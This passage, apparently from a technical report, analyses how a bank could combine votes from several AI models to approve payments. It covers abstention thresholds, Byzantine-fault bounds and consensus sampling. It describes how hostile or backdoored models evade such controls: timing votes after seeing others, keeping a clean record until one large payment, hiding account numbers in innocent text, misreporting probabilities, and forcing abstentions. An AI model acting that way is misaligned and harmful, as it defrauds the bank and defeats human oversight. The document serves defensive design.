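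*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The system answers only if one of them has a probability above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. This is convenient for a panel because the bank only has to know which tallies put the probability above 80%.

The table applies thresholds of three, four and five votes to the two examples from the previous section. In both examples, each model errs 10% of the time. The errors are independent in one, while in the other a common cause misleads all five models on 3% of requests.

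| Votes needed | Coverage, independent errors | Selective error, independent errors | Coverage, common cause | Selective error, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 0.86% | 100% | 3.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% | 95.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.002% | 69.7% | 4.3% |

If the models' errors are independent, raising the threshold from three to four makes the panel abstain on 810 of every 10,000 requests. The majority was right on 729 of those and wrong on 81, so the bank gives up nine right answers for each error it avoids. Raising the threshold from four to five gives up 729 right answers for each error avoided. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern in Chow's trade-off, where the first rejections remove the most error and later ones remove less and less.

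The bank can also use those ratios to decide how many votes to require. A three-to-two majority is wrong one time in 10, and a four-to-one majority one time in 730. By Chow's rule, three votes are enough if a wrong answer costs less than 10 times as much as an abstention, and four are best if it costs between 10 and 730 times as much. If a wrong answer costs £5,000 and a held payment costs £10 in staff time, the ratio is 500, so the bank should require four votes.

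With a common cause, requiring a fourth vote lowers selective error only slightly, and requiring a fifth raises it. A four-to-one majority is wrong about once in 2,100 times, but a unanimous panel is wrong once in 23. Under Chow's rule with a ratio of 500, the bank should therefore act on the four-to-one vote and hold the unanimous one. This odd result arises because, in the example, one dissenting vote proves that the common cause is absent. A real forgery might fool four models out of five, so the bank shouldn't distrust unanimity on this basis, but it also can't treat an agreement rate of 100% as the probability of being right.

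The main practical difficulty with Chow's rule is that it is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which no real system does, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that when the probability estimates are inaccurate, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

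A wrong "allow" loses money, while a wrong "refuse" delays a payment, which gives the bank another reason to treat the two answers differently. An abstention blocks the transfer just as a refusal does, so only the threshold for "allow" affects which transfers go through. If errors are independent, requiring four "allow" votes instead of three cuts the share of bad transfers that get through from 0.86% to 0.05%, but raises the share of good transfers blocked from 0.86% to 8.1%.

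### One model, many votes

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, studied what happens as the threshold k rises from one vote to all n. In their theory, each question has a correct answer, one wrong answer that looks right, and a scattering of other wrong answers. Bewilderment, η, is the probability that a model gives one of the scattered answers. Deceptiveness, δ, is the probability that it picks the plausible wrong answer when it doesn't do that. So:

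P(correct) = (1 − η)(1 − δ)

P(plausible but wrong) = (1 − η)δ

The group adopts an answer with at least k votes and more votes than its rival. "Yield" is coverage, and "trust" is one minus selective error. "Accuracy" is the share of all questions the group answers correctly, which equals trust times yield.

They prove that raising k can never increase accuracy or yield. They also prove that, at the lowest threshold, accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows if a question's δ is below one half, and 0% if it is above. Trust need not rise with k, and on a deceptive question it falls. With five votes, no bewilderment and a δ of 0.6, 32% of the adopted answers are right when three votes are enough, but only 12% are right when all five must agree.

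In their experiments, a higher threshold raised trust. For arithmetic, they asked 50 copies of Llama3-70B-instruct to multiply large numbers or evaluate longer expressions without showing working. For the medical task, copies of the smaller Llama3-8B-instruct read 500 notes by heart surgeons and anaesthetists and extracted three facts about each patient: how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat (ejection fraction), how narrowed the mitral valve is, and how leaky it is.

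| Task | Selective error, loosest setting | Selective error, strict threshold | Coverage at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 39% | 12% | at most 69% |
| Longer expressions | 52% | 35% | at most 74% |
| Ejection fraction | 6% | 2% | at most 96% |
| Narrowed valve | 15% | 6% | at most 95% |
| Leaky valve | 30% | 7% | at most 80% |

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss of coverage "relatively modest" and plot it as curves. The last column gives the upper limit on coverage that their results imply. Accuracy can't rise with the threshold, so coverage can't exceed the best accuracy divided by the trust at the strict threshold. For the leaky valve, that is 0.74 / 0.93, or about 80%. At least a fifth of those patients and nearly a third of the multiplication problems therefore got no answer. This may be fine for labelling records that a person can finish by hand,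 but in a payment system it would mean holding many payments.

All the votes in each of these groups come from repeated calls to one model, but δ depends on both the question and the model. If a model is guessing, its answers vary, and a strict threshold removes them. If it reliably gives the plausible wrong answer, fifty copies will give it too. A different model might have a lower δ on the same question and disagree. By calling one model fifty times, the bank could find the invoices on which that model's answers vary, but not the ones it consistently gets wrong.

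### Reading chemical structures

A test with four different programs shows more clearly what disagreement is good for. Chemists publish molecules as drawings, and recognition engines convert the drawings into text that a computer can search. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) tested four engines on 263 drawings with verified structures from chemistry journals. Three of the engines are public tools, and the fourth is the team's own vision-language model.

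One molecule can have several correct spellings in the usual notation, so the system first converts each reading to a standard identifier and counts how many engines produced the same one. It discards readings it can't convert. The threshold stays at a fixed number of engines, so a single remaining reading counts as one vote and goes to a person for review.

When the panel had to answer for every drawing, it was right on 74.5%, against 70.7% for the best single engine, and the confidence intervals overlap. On three other collections, the panel ranged from 1.6 percentage points ahead of the best engine to 0.6 points behind it. Judged by these figures, the panel hardly justifies running four engines.

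The agreement count was far more useful for deciding which readings to keep. Guan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right reading has a higher agreement count than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agreement count scored 0.916, compared with 0.666 for the confidence score that one of the engines reports for its own readings.

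The last two columns below show what each step up in the threshold removes.

| Engines that must agree | Coverage | Selective error | Wrong readings removed | Right readings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (answer everything) | 100% | 25.5% | – | – |
| 2 | 81.7% | 11.2% | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 52.1% | 1.5% | 22 | 56 |
| 4 | 22.4% | 1.7% | 1 | 77 |

The first step removes 43 errors and loses five correct readings, while the last step removes one error and loses 77. These results show the diminishing returns in Chow's trade-off in real data, with engines whose errors are certainly not all independent.

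A vote without abstention looks nearly useless because it can only choose among readings the engines have already produced. On the 48 drawings where no two engines agreed, it was right 10% of the time. Counting matches identifies such readings but doesn't correct them, so it helps only if the system can decline to use them. Requiring three engines to agree cut the error rate among accepted readings by a factor of 1.8 on one collection, 3.0 and 7.7 on two others, and 11.8 on the journal drawings.

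The bank shouldn't expect gains that large. These engines differ in design and training more than five general-purpose language models are likely to. There are also many ways to misread a molecule, so two engines seldom make the same mistake by chance. A decision on a transfer has only one wrong answer, so two models that both misjudge it will agree.

### Amazon's agreement threshold

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that abstains when its models disagree. It belongs to Bedrock, the company's platform for building AI applications, and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes its purpose as checking a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Its models vote on what a text means instead of whether it is true. A check runs as follows:

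1. The company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into logical rules and a list of variables. One rule might be that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave.
2. An employee tells the chatbot that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that she is eligible. The service gives this exchange to several models. Each one independently translates it into premises (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible).
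3. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements mathematically, works out which translations mean the same thing. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree.
4. The service compares the score with a threshold that the company has set between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, it returns "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS" with up to two competing interpretations and examples of how they differ.
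5. If the score is high enough, the solver tests the translation against the policy and returns a result such as "VALID" or "INVALID".
6. The company's own software decides what to do next, because the service reports its findings and never blocks anything itself.

Lowering the threshold may change less than a customer expects. Suppose two of three models agree and the threshold is 0.6. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the majority translation gets a definite result, but the third model's translation falls below the threshold and adds an ambiguity finding. The overall result is the worst individual finding, and ambiguity ranks worst, so software that reads only the overall result would still receive "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS".

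AWS doesn't explain what happens to the score when a model times out or returns something unusable. The result "NO_TRANSLATIONS" covers text that the policy's variables can't express, not failed calls. An, Bayless and colleagues give the formula behind the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. It divides the number of supporting translations by the number of translations in a list, which the program builds by asking each model in turn. They don't specify what a failed call adds to the list. If it adds an empty entry, two matching translations out of three score 2/3, which is below the default threshold of 3/3. If it adds nothing, the same two score 2/2 and meet the threshold, as would a single translation if the other two calls failed. A customer who relies on the score should find out which of these happens.

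The same paper measures what the threshold buys. The test set has 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 follow from the policy and 558 don't.

| Translation method | Valid statements approved | Other statements approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three models, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Three models, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |

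Requiring all three models to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones, or about nine for each error avoided. Under this rule, the service approved only 15% of the statements it should have.

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the strictest setting, although 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. Both figures come from the same ten errors, but soundness is calculated by dividing them by all 1,689 decisions rather than by approvals alone, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. A bank choosing a product on a figure like this should ask what the denominator is. For comparison, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge with extended thinking approved 622 of the valid statements, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong.

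### Errors that the threshold misses

A higher threshold can't make a correct minority's answer win; at best, it leads to an abstention. If two of the bank's five models spot a forgery and three don't, raising the threshold from three votes to four turns a wrong payment into an abstention. If only one model spots it, the payment still passes four to one. Requiring all five to agree would prevent that, but it would also hold 41% of good payments, even if the models' errors were independent.

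In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026), a majority vote of three small open models did worse than the best of the three on all four test sets, averaging 52.2% against 55.6%. On questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a non-committal option, the majority chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time and the best single model 33.7%. A separate program, trained to judge answers by features such as their similarity and the quality of their reasoning, lowered this to 26.1%. These results deserve some caution because one of the paper's examples has two careful models outnumbered by models that repeat a myth about vaccines, which can't happen with a panel of three.

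Models can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example "Can they take leave?", with no indication of who "they" are. Capable models may well read it differently, and better models wouldn't help. A badly described variable has the same effect. If the description of an employee's length of service doesn't mention months, one model may record two years as 2 and another as 24. AWS advises customers to improve the descriptions before lowering the threshold.

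The bank would have this problem if it asked whether a transfer was "within the limit" when the customer had both a per-payment limit and a monthly limit. The panel would keep splitting on good invoices, and abstaining on them would reduce coverage without improving safety. Someone should therefore read a sample of the split votes. If they cluster on one type of invoice, the wording of the question is a likely cause.

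Errors that all the models share pass any threshold. In the chemistry study, a looser rule for matching readings would have added 2,193 labels to a collection drawn from open-access articles. For all of these labels, engines had agreed on a fragment or a placeholder instead of a complete molecule. Counting votes could not remove them, but a simple chemical check did.

Amazon's models share a limitation by design, since they all translate into the same list of variables. AWS gives the example of someone who claims "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, every model can leave out the word "fake", and the service may find the claim valid. The service may list the omitted words, but only customers who read that list will notice the omission. A confidence of 1.0 means only that the models agreed, though AWS's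 page on test results describes it as "maximum certainty" that the translation is accurate.

What the models agree on also matters. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that two translations can lead a solver to the same verdict and still mean different things. In its example, a "greater than" sign is reversed, and the solver finds both versions satisfiable. A vote on the verdicts would count this as agreement, but comparing the translations themselves, as Amazon does, can catch the difference. The bank could similarly ask each model for the payee, amount and account number along with its vote, so that it doesn't count "allow" votes based on different account numbers as agreement on the same transfer.

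### Setting the threshold and checking it again

To set the threshold, the bank needs past transfers with known outcomes, as it does for measuring joint errors. It should use transfers that were not used to choose the models or write the prompts. The panel should run on them exactly as it would in service, with the same time limits, so that votes go missing at a realistic rate.

The bank then divides the transfers into two groups. It tries each threshold on the first group and, among those that keep selective error below the bank's limit, picks the one with the highest coverage. It then tests that threshold once on the second group. This second test is necessary because the best result out of several is usually due partly to chance.

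Guan and colleagues chose their thresholds and measured accuracy on the same drawings, which they acknowledge flatters the results. They therefore add a guaranteed minimum that allows for chance and for having tried several thresholds. With three engines in agreement, 98.5% of the accepted readings were right, but the guaranteed minimum is 94.0% because only 137 readings passed the threshold. Strict limits require far more data. To be reasonably sure that selective error is below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 adopted answers without a mistake.

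Adding a model can make the same threshold less strict. When Guan and colleagues added a fifth engine and still required three to agree, coverage on the journal drawings rose from 52.5% to 67.3%, and selective error rose from 2.2% to 4.5%. The rise in error could be chance, since it amounts to three errors against eight. But the required agreement fell from 75% to 60%, so they recommend stating the threshold as a share, along with the panel size, and recalibrating whenever the panel changes. Kallem's trained program also needs retraining or adapting when one of its three models changes.

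The share of approved transfers that are bad depends on the inputs as well as the panel. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transfers is bad and the panel performs as in the common-cause example, with three votes needed. About 3 in every 100,000 approved transfers are then bad. If a wave of fraud raises the share of bad transfers to 1 in 100, that figure rises to about 35 in 100,000, even though no model has become less accurate. A new type of forgery would probably make the models less accurate as well.

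Thresholds sometimes carry over to new data. Guan and colleagues applied theirs unchanged to patent figures, hand-drawn structures and a third collection, and readings on which three engines agreed were right 95.8% to 99.2% of the time. These weren't random samples, but a chemist who checked 400 labels from new articles found similar or better results. Coverage varied much more, from 52.5% on the journal drawings to 95.0% on the hand-drawn ones.

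The bank can detect a change in coverage the same day by counting abstentions. Measuring selective error takes longer, because somebody has to establish which approved payments were bad, and a fraud may take weeks to surface. A sudden change in coverage is therefore a good reason to measure selective error again. Steady coverage is only weak evidence that selective error hasn't risen, since a forgery that fools every model doesn't cause any abstentions. To catch such forgeries, staff would have to check a random sample of approved payments every month against records that the models never saw.

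## What can be guaranteed when some of the models are hostile or compromised?

An attacker can deliberately make a model fail, for example by breaking into the account that runs it or by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Here, a hostile model is any panel member whose answers an attacker controls, and f is the number of hostile models. Computer scientists call such members Byzantine, after a puzzle in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. An honest model is one that no attacker controls, however often it is wrong.

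A hostile model can approve a forged invoice, refuse a valid one or stay silent. It can also vote normally for months and then misbehave on a single large payment. Its past error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and the bank needs limits that hold however the hostile models vote.

### How many hostile votes a panel can absorb

Suppose the counting program is trustworthy, each model has one vote, and the bank releases a transfer when at least t models answer "allow". The threshold has to meet two conditions:

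- t must be at least f + 1. The hostile models can supply f votes between them, so a release then needs at least one honest vote.
- t must be at most n − f. If the hostile models withhold their votes, only n − f honest ones remain, and a higher threshold would block every payment.

Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 is no more than n − f, so n must be at least 2f + 1. A panel of five can therefore tolerate two hostile models, but only with a threshold of three. If one model is hostile, a threshold of two, three or four meets both conditions.

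Honest models also time out. If c of them do, the second condition becomes t ≤ n − f − c, and the panel needs at least 2f + c + 1 members. With five models and a threshold of three, the bank can cope with one hostile model and one timeout. If two models are hostile, a single timeout lets them block any payment.

These limits apply to rules that require a fixed number of votes. The rule in the six-step example requires two thirds of the valid responses and a quorum of three, so it can release money on two "allow" votes. It therefore guarantees that at least one honest model voted "allow" only if at most one model is hostile, whereas a fixed threshold of three guarantees this with up to two hostile models.

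### An honest supporter can be wrong

The guarantee is only that at least one honest model voted for the payment, and the forgery may have fooled that model. To withstand h honest mistakes as well as f hostile votes, the threshold has to be at least f + h + 1.

The table shows the difference for five models. Each honest model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the hostile models always vote for the wrong answer.

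| Hostile models | Bad transfer paid, t = 3 | Good transfer blocked, t = 3 | Bad transfer paid, t = 4 | Good transfer blocked, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.37% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 19% | 100% |

With two hostile models and a threshold of three, the panel meets both conditions, yet more than a quarter of bad transfers go through because a mistaken approval from any one of the three honest models supplies the third vote. One honest model working alone would let fewer through. In practice, a panel of five gives useful protection against one hostile model, and the bank shouldn't treat "tolerates two" as a safety rating.

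Honest models can also make the same mistake when there is no attacker. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were wrong on 23% of the graduate-level science questions on which they all agreed.

More elaborate ways of combining answers have the same weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which some models write answers, others score them, and the program combines the scores, limiting the effect of extreme ones. In one test, the system still chose the correct answer with six hostile evaluators, the theoretical limit for that method. But this depended on the answers and their scores being good enough.

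### When there is no trusted counter

Some systems have no central program to count the votes. Each machine sends its vote to the others and does its own count, so a hostile machine can send different votes to different machines. According to *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, such a system needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f hostile ones, because in a smaller system two sets of honest machines can commit to conflicting answers.

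This can happen with five machines when A, B and C are honest and D and E are hostile. Since two machines might never reply, each honest machine must decide once it has three votes, including its own. A votes to allow a payment, and D and E both send it "allow" votes, so A counts three votes and releases the money. B votes to refuse, and D and E both send it "refuse" votes, so B counts three votes and records the payment as blocked.

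To prevent this, any two groups of n − f votes must share an honest member. Two such groups share at least n − 2f members, and up to f of those may be hostile, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1. Without a trusted counter, five machines can therefore tolerate only one hostile member, and seven are needed to tolerate two.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a system in which models vote to make business tasks more reliable, justifies a panel of 2f + 1 differently. It treats wrong answers as crash faults, in which a machine stops. The analogy is loose because a mistaken model, unlike a crashed machine, still votes. Even so, a panel of 2f + 1 can outvote f wrong answers if the other f + 1 models are right and one trustworthy program counts the votes. The bank has such a program, so it can use the smaller bound, but an attacker who takes over that program doesn't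 need to control any of the models.

The program should also keep votes secret until it has collected all of them. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tests its protocol against "rushing" attackers, which read the honest messages in a round before sending their own. At the bank, a hostile model that could see the other votes would need to vote "allow" on a forged invoice only when two others had already done so, and could keep a clean record by voting correctly the rest of the time.

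Weighting votes by each model's stated confidence would remove the guarantee, because a hostile model can report full confidence in any answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for this weakness and instead lets the models that receive an answer judge its reliability. In a panel with a central counter, giving every vote equal weight avoids the problem.

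### Suppressed votes and forced abstention

An attacker may be able to silence honest models without controlling them. For example, an attack on a provider's network or an oversized document could make a model time out. The effect depends on how the bank counts missing votes.

Suppose one hostile model and one mistaken honest model vote "allow" on a forged invoice, and the other three vote "refuse". If the attacker silences two of those three, two "allow" votes and one "refuse" vote remain. That meets the quorum and the two-thirds threshold under the six-step rule, so the bank pays. Under a fixed threshold of three "allow" votes, silencing models can't release a payment, because it doesn't add an "allow" vote.

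The attacker can still block a payment by stopping three of the five models from answering "allow", through any mix of hostile and suppressed votes. This is forced abstention, and it is effectively a denial of service when the rule refuses by default. Competitors or extortionists might want only the delay. A thief might use it to weaken the control, hoping that staff who face a queue of blocked payments will lower the threshold or approve them without proper checks.

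When models from several companies fail on the same payments, an attacker may be causing the failures. The bank should treat any request to lower the threshold during that time as suspicious.

### Consensus sampling for free text

Voting requires answers that can match. If the bank asks five models to write an email to a supplier, no two emails will be identical, so each gets one vote. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares probabilities instead of votes.

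A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, giving each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the chance that the model would have produced it, even if another model wrote it. If one model hides an account number in an innocent-looking email, it may give that exact email a much higher probability than honest models do. A reader might see nothing wrong, and Kalai and colleagues point to proofs that inspection alone can't detect some hidden messages and planted flaws in code.

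Their algorithm uses k models, of which it assumes that at least s are safe. It doesn't need to know which ones. R is the largest number of attempts:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a candidate text.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that text, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the result.
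4. If the candidate fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

A text is likely to pass if enough models could have written it, and very unlikely to pass if only a few could. This rule also discards good answers that only one model would have thought of. Kalai and colleagues accept that loss because a model that gives an answer no other model would give may be malicious. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that was approved by NIST, the American standards agency, and turned out years later to contain an intentional backdoor.

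The division in step 3 makes the mathematics simple. The chance of drawing a given text in step 1 is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance that one round returns the text is the average of its s smallest probabilities. Adding this up over every possible text gives Z, the chance that a round returns anything at all. The system abstains only if all R rounds fail, so:

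P(abstain) = (1 − Z)ᴿ

The risk bound follows from the same step. For any harmful text, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average that the s safest models give it. In one round, the chance of returning something harmful is therefore no more than the average risk of those models. Over R rounds, it can be at most R times as large:

P(harmful output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

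If the safe models each produce harmful text once in a million attempts and R is 20, the combined risk is at most 20 in a million, whatever the other models do. This bound applies to every possible set of bad outputs, so nobody has to define "harmful" in advance. It also limits hidden messages to at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per response, or two bits when R is 3.

### A worked example

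In an example with k = 3 models, s = 2 are safe. The two safe models each write "a" half the time and "b" half the time. The third is hostile and always writes "u".

| Candidate | Sorted probabilities | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 75% |
| b | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 75% |
| u | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0% |

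The algorithm never returns "u". Z is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so each round has a 50% chance of returning a safe answer. With three rounds, the system abstains 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If the hostile model behaved like the other two, Z would be 1, so the first candidate would always pass and the system would never abstain.

Now suppose that two models always write "u" and only one is safe. The sorted probabilities for "u" are 0, 1 and 1, so it passes 75% of the time when a model proposes it, while "a" and "b" never pass because two of the three models would never write them. Within three rounds, the system returns "u" 87.5% of the time and otherwise abstains. This doesn't break the bound, but the two safest models now include a hostile one, so their average risk is 0.5. The bound is three times that, or 1.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

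The abstention rate is 12.5% in both cases, so the bank can't use it to tell whether the panel is working or the attacker has compromised it.

Setting s to 1 protects against two hostile models, but it gives each model a veto:

| Models that always write "u" | s | "u" returned | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

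With s = 1, only the smallest probability counts. A hostile model can assign zero probability to every text except its own, so that the system never answers. The risk bound still holds, because never answering does no harm.

Consensus sampling is closely related to counting votes. If each model's answer to a given question never varies, consensus sampling can return an answer only when at least k − s + 1 models give it. This is the familiar f + 1 threshold, where f = k − s is the number of hostile models the system allows for. For a decision between "allow" and "refuse", the bank can therefore count votes and avoid abstaining at random when enough models agree. Consensus sampling is worth the extra effort when the output is free text or code.

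### Where the method stops working

Safe models have to give similar texts similar probabilities, and for long texts they often don't. Kalai and colleagues measure this by taking, for every possible text, the smallest probability that any of the safe models gives it, and adding these up. The total, called the overlap, is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same thing. If the safe models are a majority, the chance of abstaining is at most:

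(1 − overlap / s)ᴿ

With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, this limit is 0.9ᴿ, or 73% for three rounds. Using 20 rounds lowers it to about 12% but raises the risk multiplier from 3 to 20. An overlap of 0.2 may be optimistic for an email of several paragraphs, because small differences in style build up with every token. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by identical methods had very little overlap.

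Their own test with a real model, the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, avoids this problem. It used 30 short prompts and three sources. Two sources drew ordinary pictures, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its pictures. The altered pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them. Consensus sampling never returned an altered picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

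But both ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete. The set-up is in effect the same as the worked example, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The results match these rates within the margin of error for 30 prompts. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not show that different companies' models would overlap enough.

The method also assumes that the program can read each model's true probabilities. Suppose the two safe models in the worked example each give "u" a probability of 0.001. If the program reads the hostile model's true probability of 1, it accepts "u" only 0.3% of the time. If the hostile model reports 0.001 instead, all three figures match and the program always accepts "u". A third of all rounds would then return it. The bank would have to run the models itself or trust whoever reports the figures.

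Even with accurate figures, the bound covers one response at a time. A hostile model could leak a little in each of many emails.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that hostile models working together can weaken it further. A system for medicine or programming, it argues, has to return an answer to ordinary questions. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), runs the same R rounds but saves every rejected candidate. If all the rounds fail, it enters a "trace phase":

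1. Keep the s saved candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all R of them if R is smaller than s.
2. For each of these, add up the k − s largest probabilities that any models give it.
3. Return the candidate with the largest sum.

Step 2 can favor a candidate that some models rate highly even if the others don't, which consensus sampling is meant to prevent. In the worked example with one hostile model, k − s is 1, so each candidate's score is the highest probability that any model gives it. "u" scores 1, while "a" and "b" score 0.5. If "u" is among the two candidates that survive step 1, step 2 selects it.

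The trace phase begins when all three rounds fail, which happens 12.5% of the time. Each rejected candidate has a two-thirds chance of being "u", and "u" survives step 1 if at least two of the three are "u", which has a probability of 20/27, or 74%. RCS therefore returns "u" about 9.3% of the time, whereas consensus sampling never does. Continuing to sample until something passes would also avoid abstention here, taking two rounds on average and never returning "u".

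*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* bounds the risk of RCS by the consensus-sampling bound plus an extra term, the chance of entering the trace phase multiplied by the chance that this phase returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as the number of rounds, R, grows, but it shrinks slowly when the overlap, Z, is small. If Z is 0.01, RCS still enters the trace phase 82% of the time after 20 rounds.

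Kalai and colleagues prove that, without abstention, no rule can guarantee a risk multiplier below 1/Z, and that only continued sampling achieves 1/Z. When Z is small, a system that always answers therefore has only a weak worst-case guarantee. In the worked example, 1/Z is 2, but RCS has no finite multiplier because it sometimes returns a text that neither safe model would ever write.

RCS does better in its own experiments, which simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. The main measure is the "safe rate", the share of runs that ended with a response from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The share of runs that returned an unsafe model's response is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

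| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe models in the minority | RCS | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models colluding | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models colluding | RCS | 68% | 32% | 0% |

RCS returned about twice as many responses from unsafe models as consensus sampling in both settings. But when consensus sampling returned a response, it came from a safe model only 72% of the time, compared with 83% for RCS. Under collusion, the figures were 9% and 68%. Someone who needs an answer every time might reasonably prefer RCS. The bank can hold a payment when it gets no answer, so the doubling of unsafe responses matters more to it.

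The experiments also suggest that the extra term is not negligible, because RCS enters its trace phase when consensus sampling would abstain, which happened on 72% to 83% of runs. A variant of RCS flips a coin after the last round to decide whether to abstain or start the trace phase. In the worked example, this would halve the share of "u" to about 4.6%.

In another variant, for services that don't reveal probabilities, each model scores every candidate instead. This makes the method easier to use, but it has the same problem as stated confidence, because a hostile model can give its own text any score.

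### Unanimity or a quorum of teachers

The choice between requiring agreement from every model and requiring it from most of them also arises in training. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a company that buys training data for one task from several suppliers, some of whom may have tampered with it. They train a separate "teacher" model on each supplier's data. The teachers then write new training examples together, and a fresh "student" model is trained on them.

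At each step, a rule combines the teachers' probabilities for each possible next token. Under unanimity, a token gets the lowest probability any teacher gives it. With a quorum of three out of four, it gets the third-highest. The program then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Narang and colleagues use "quorum" for what this report calls an approval threshold.

One experiment tested whether the rules would keep a useful habit that one teacher lacked. Three of the four teachers had learned to end every answer with a joke, which stood in for the skill the company wanted. Each teacher had also learned to open its answers with its own odd prefix, which stood in for tampering. Unanimity kept the joke in none of 128 answers, because the fourth teacher had not learned it. The quorum kept it in 104, and the student trained on the quorum's examples produced it in 115. None of these answers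 had any of the odd prefixes.

In a second experiment, all four teachers learned to sort spoken commands by purpose, and one, two or three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were harmful. The last column gives the count under a rule that changes the original model's probabilities only where all four teachers moved them in the same direction.

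| Teachers with harmful training | Quorum of three | Unanimity | Only changes that all teachers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 of 4 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 36 | 13 | 3 |

With three bad teachers, the quorum offered almost no protection, as the f + 1 condition predicts. It gave 36 harmful answers, while each bad teacher alone gave 39 to 46. With two bad teachers, the condition was met, but 13 answers were still harmful, probably because the rule checks agreement one token at a time. A good teacher can rate each next token as plausible even if it would not produce the whole piece of advice itself.

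Unanimity also did worse than the quorum when only one teacher was bad. That teacher can lower the probability of safe words, and under unanimity the others can't restore it. The gap between eight and one may be partly chance, since the 80 answers came from only 16 questions. The rule in the last column did best overall, but it relies on the original model being safe, and that model gave one harmful answer in 80.

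Narang and colleagues also ran consensus sampling on the same teachers, with up to 20 rounds. With s = 1, it returned only one or two of the 80 medical answers but about 90% of the answers on the command-sorting task, where the format leaves less room for variation. When they raised s to 3 with one bad teacher, it returned 78 medical answers, one of them harmful. The good teachers had learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points, so they overlapped far more than independent models would.

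### One attacker with several votes

All these bounds assume a known limit on how many models an attacker could control. That limit depends more on who is behind the models than on how many there are. If three of the bank's five models are the same model sold by different companies, a single backdoor gives the attacker three votes and control of every payment. Narang and colleagues warn of the same weakness in training data, where one actor posing as several suppliers can fake the agreement that the method relies on.

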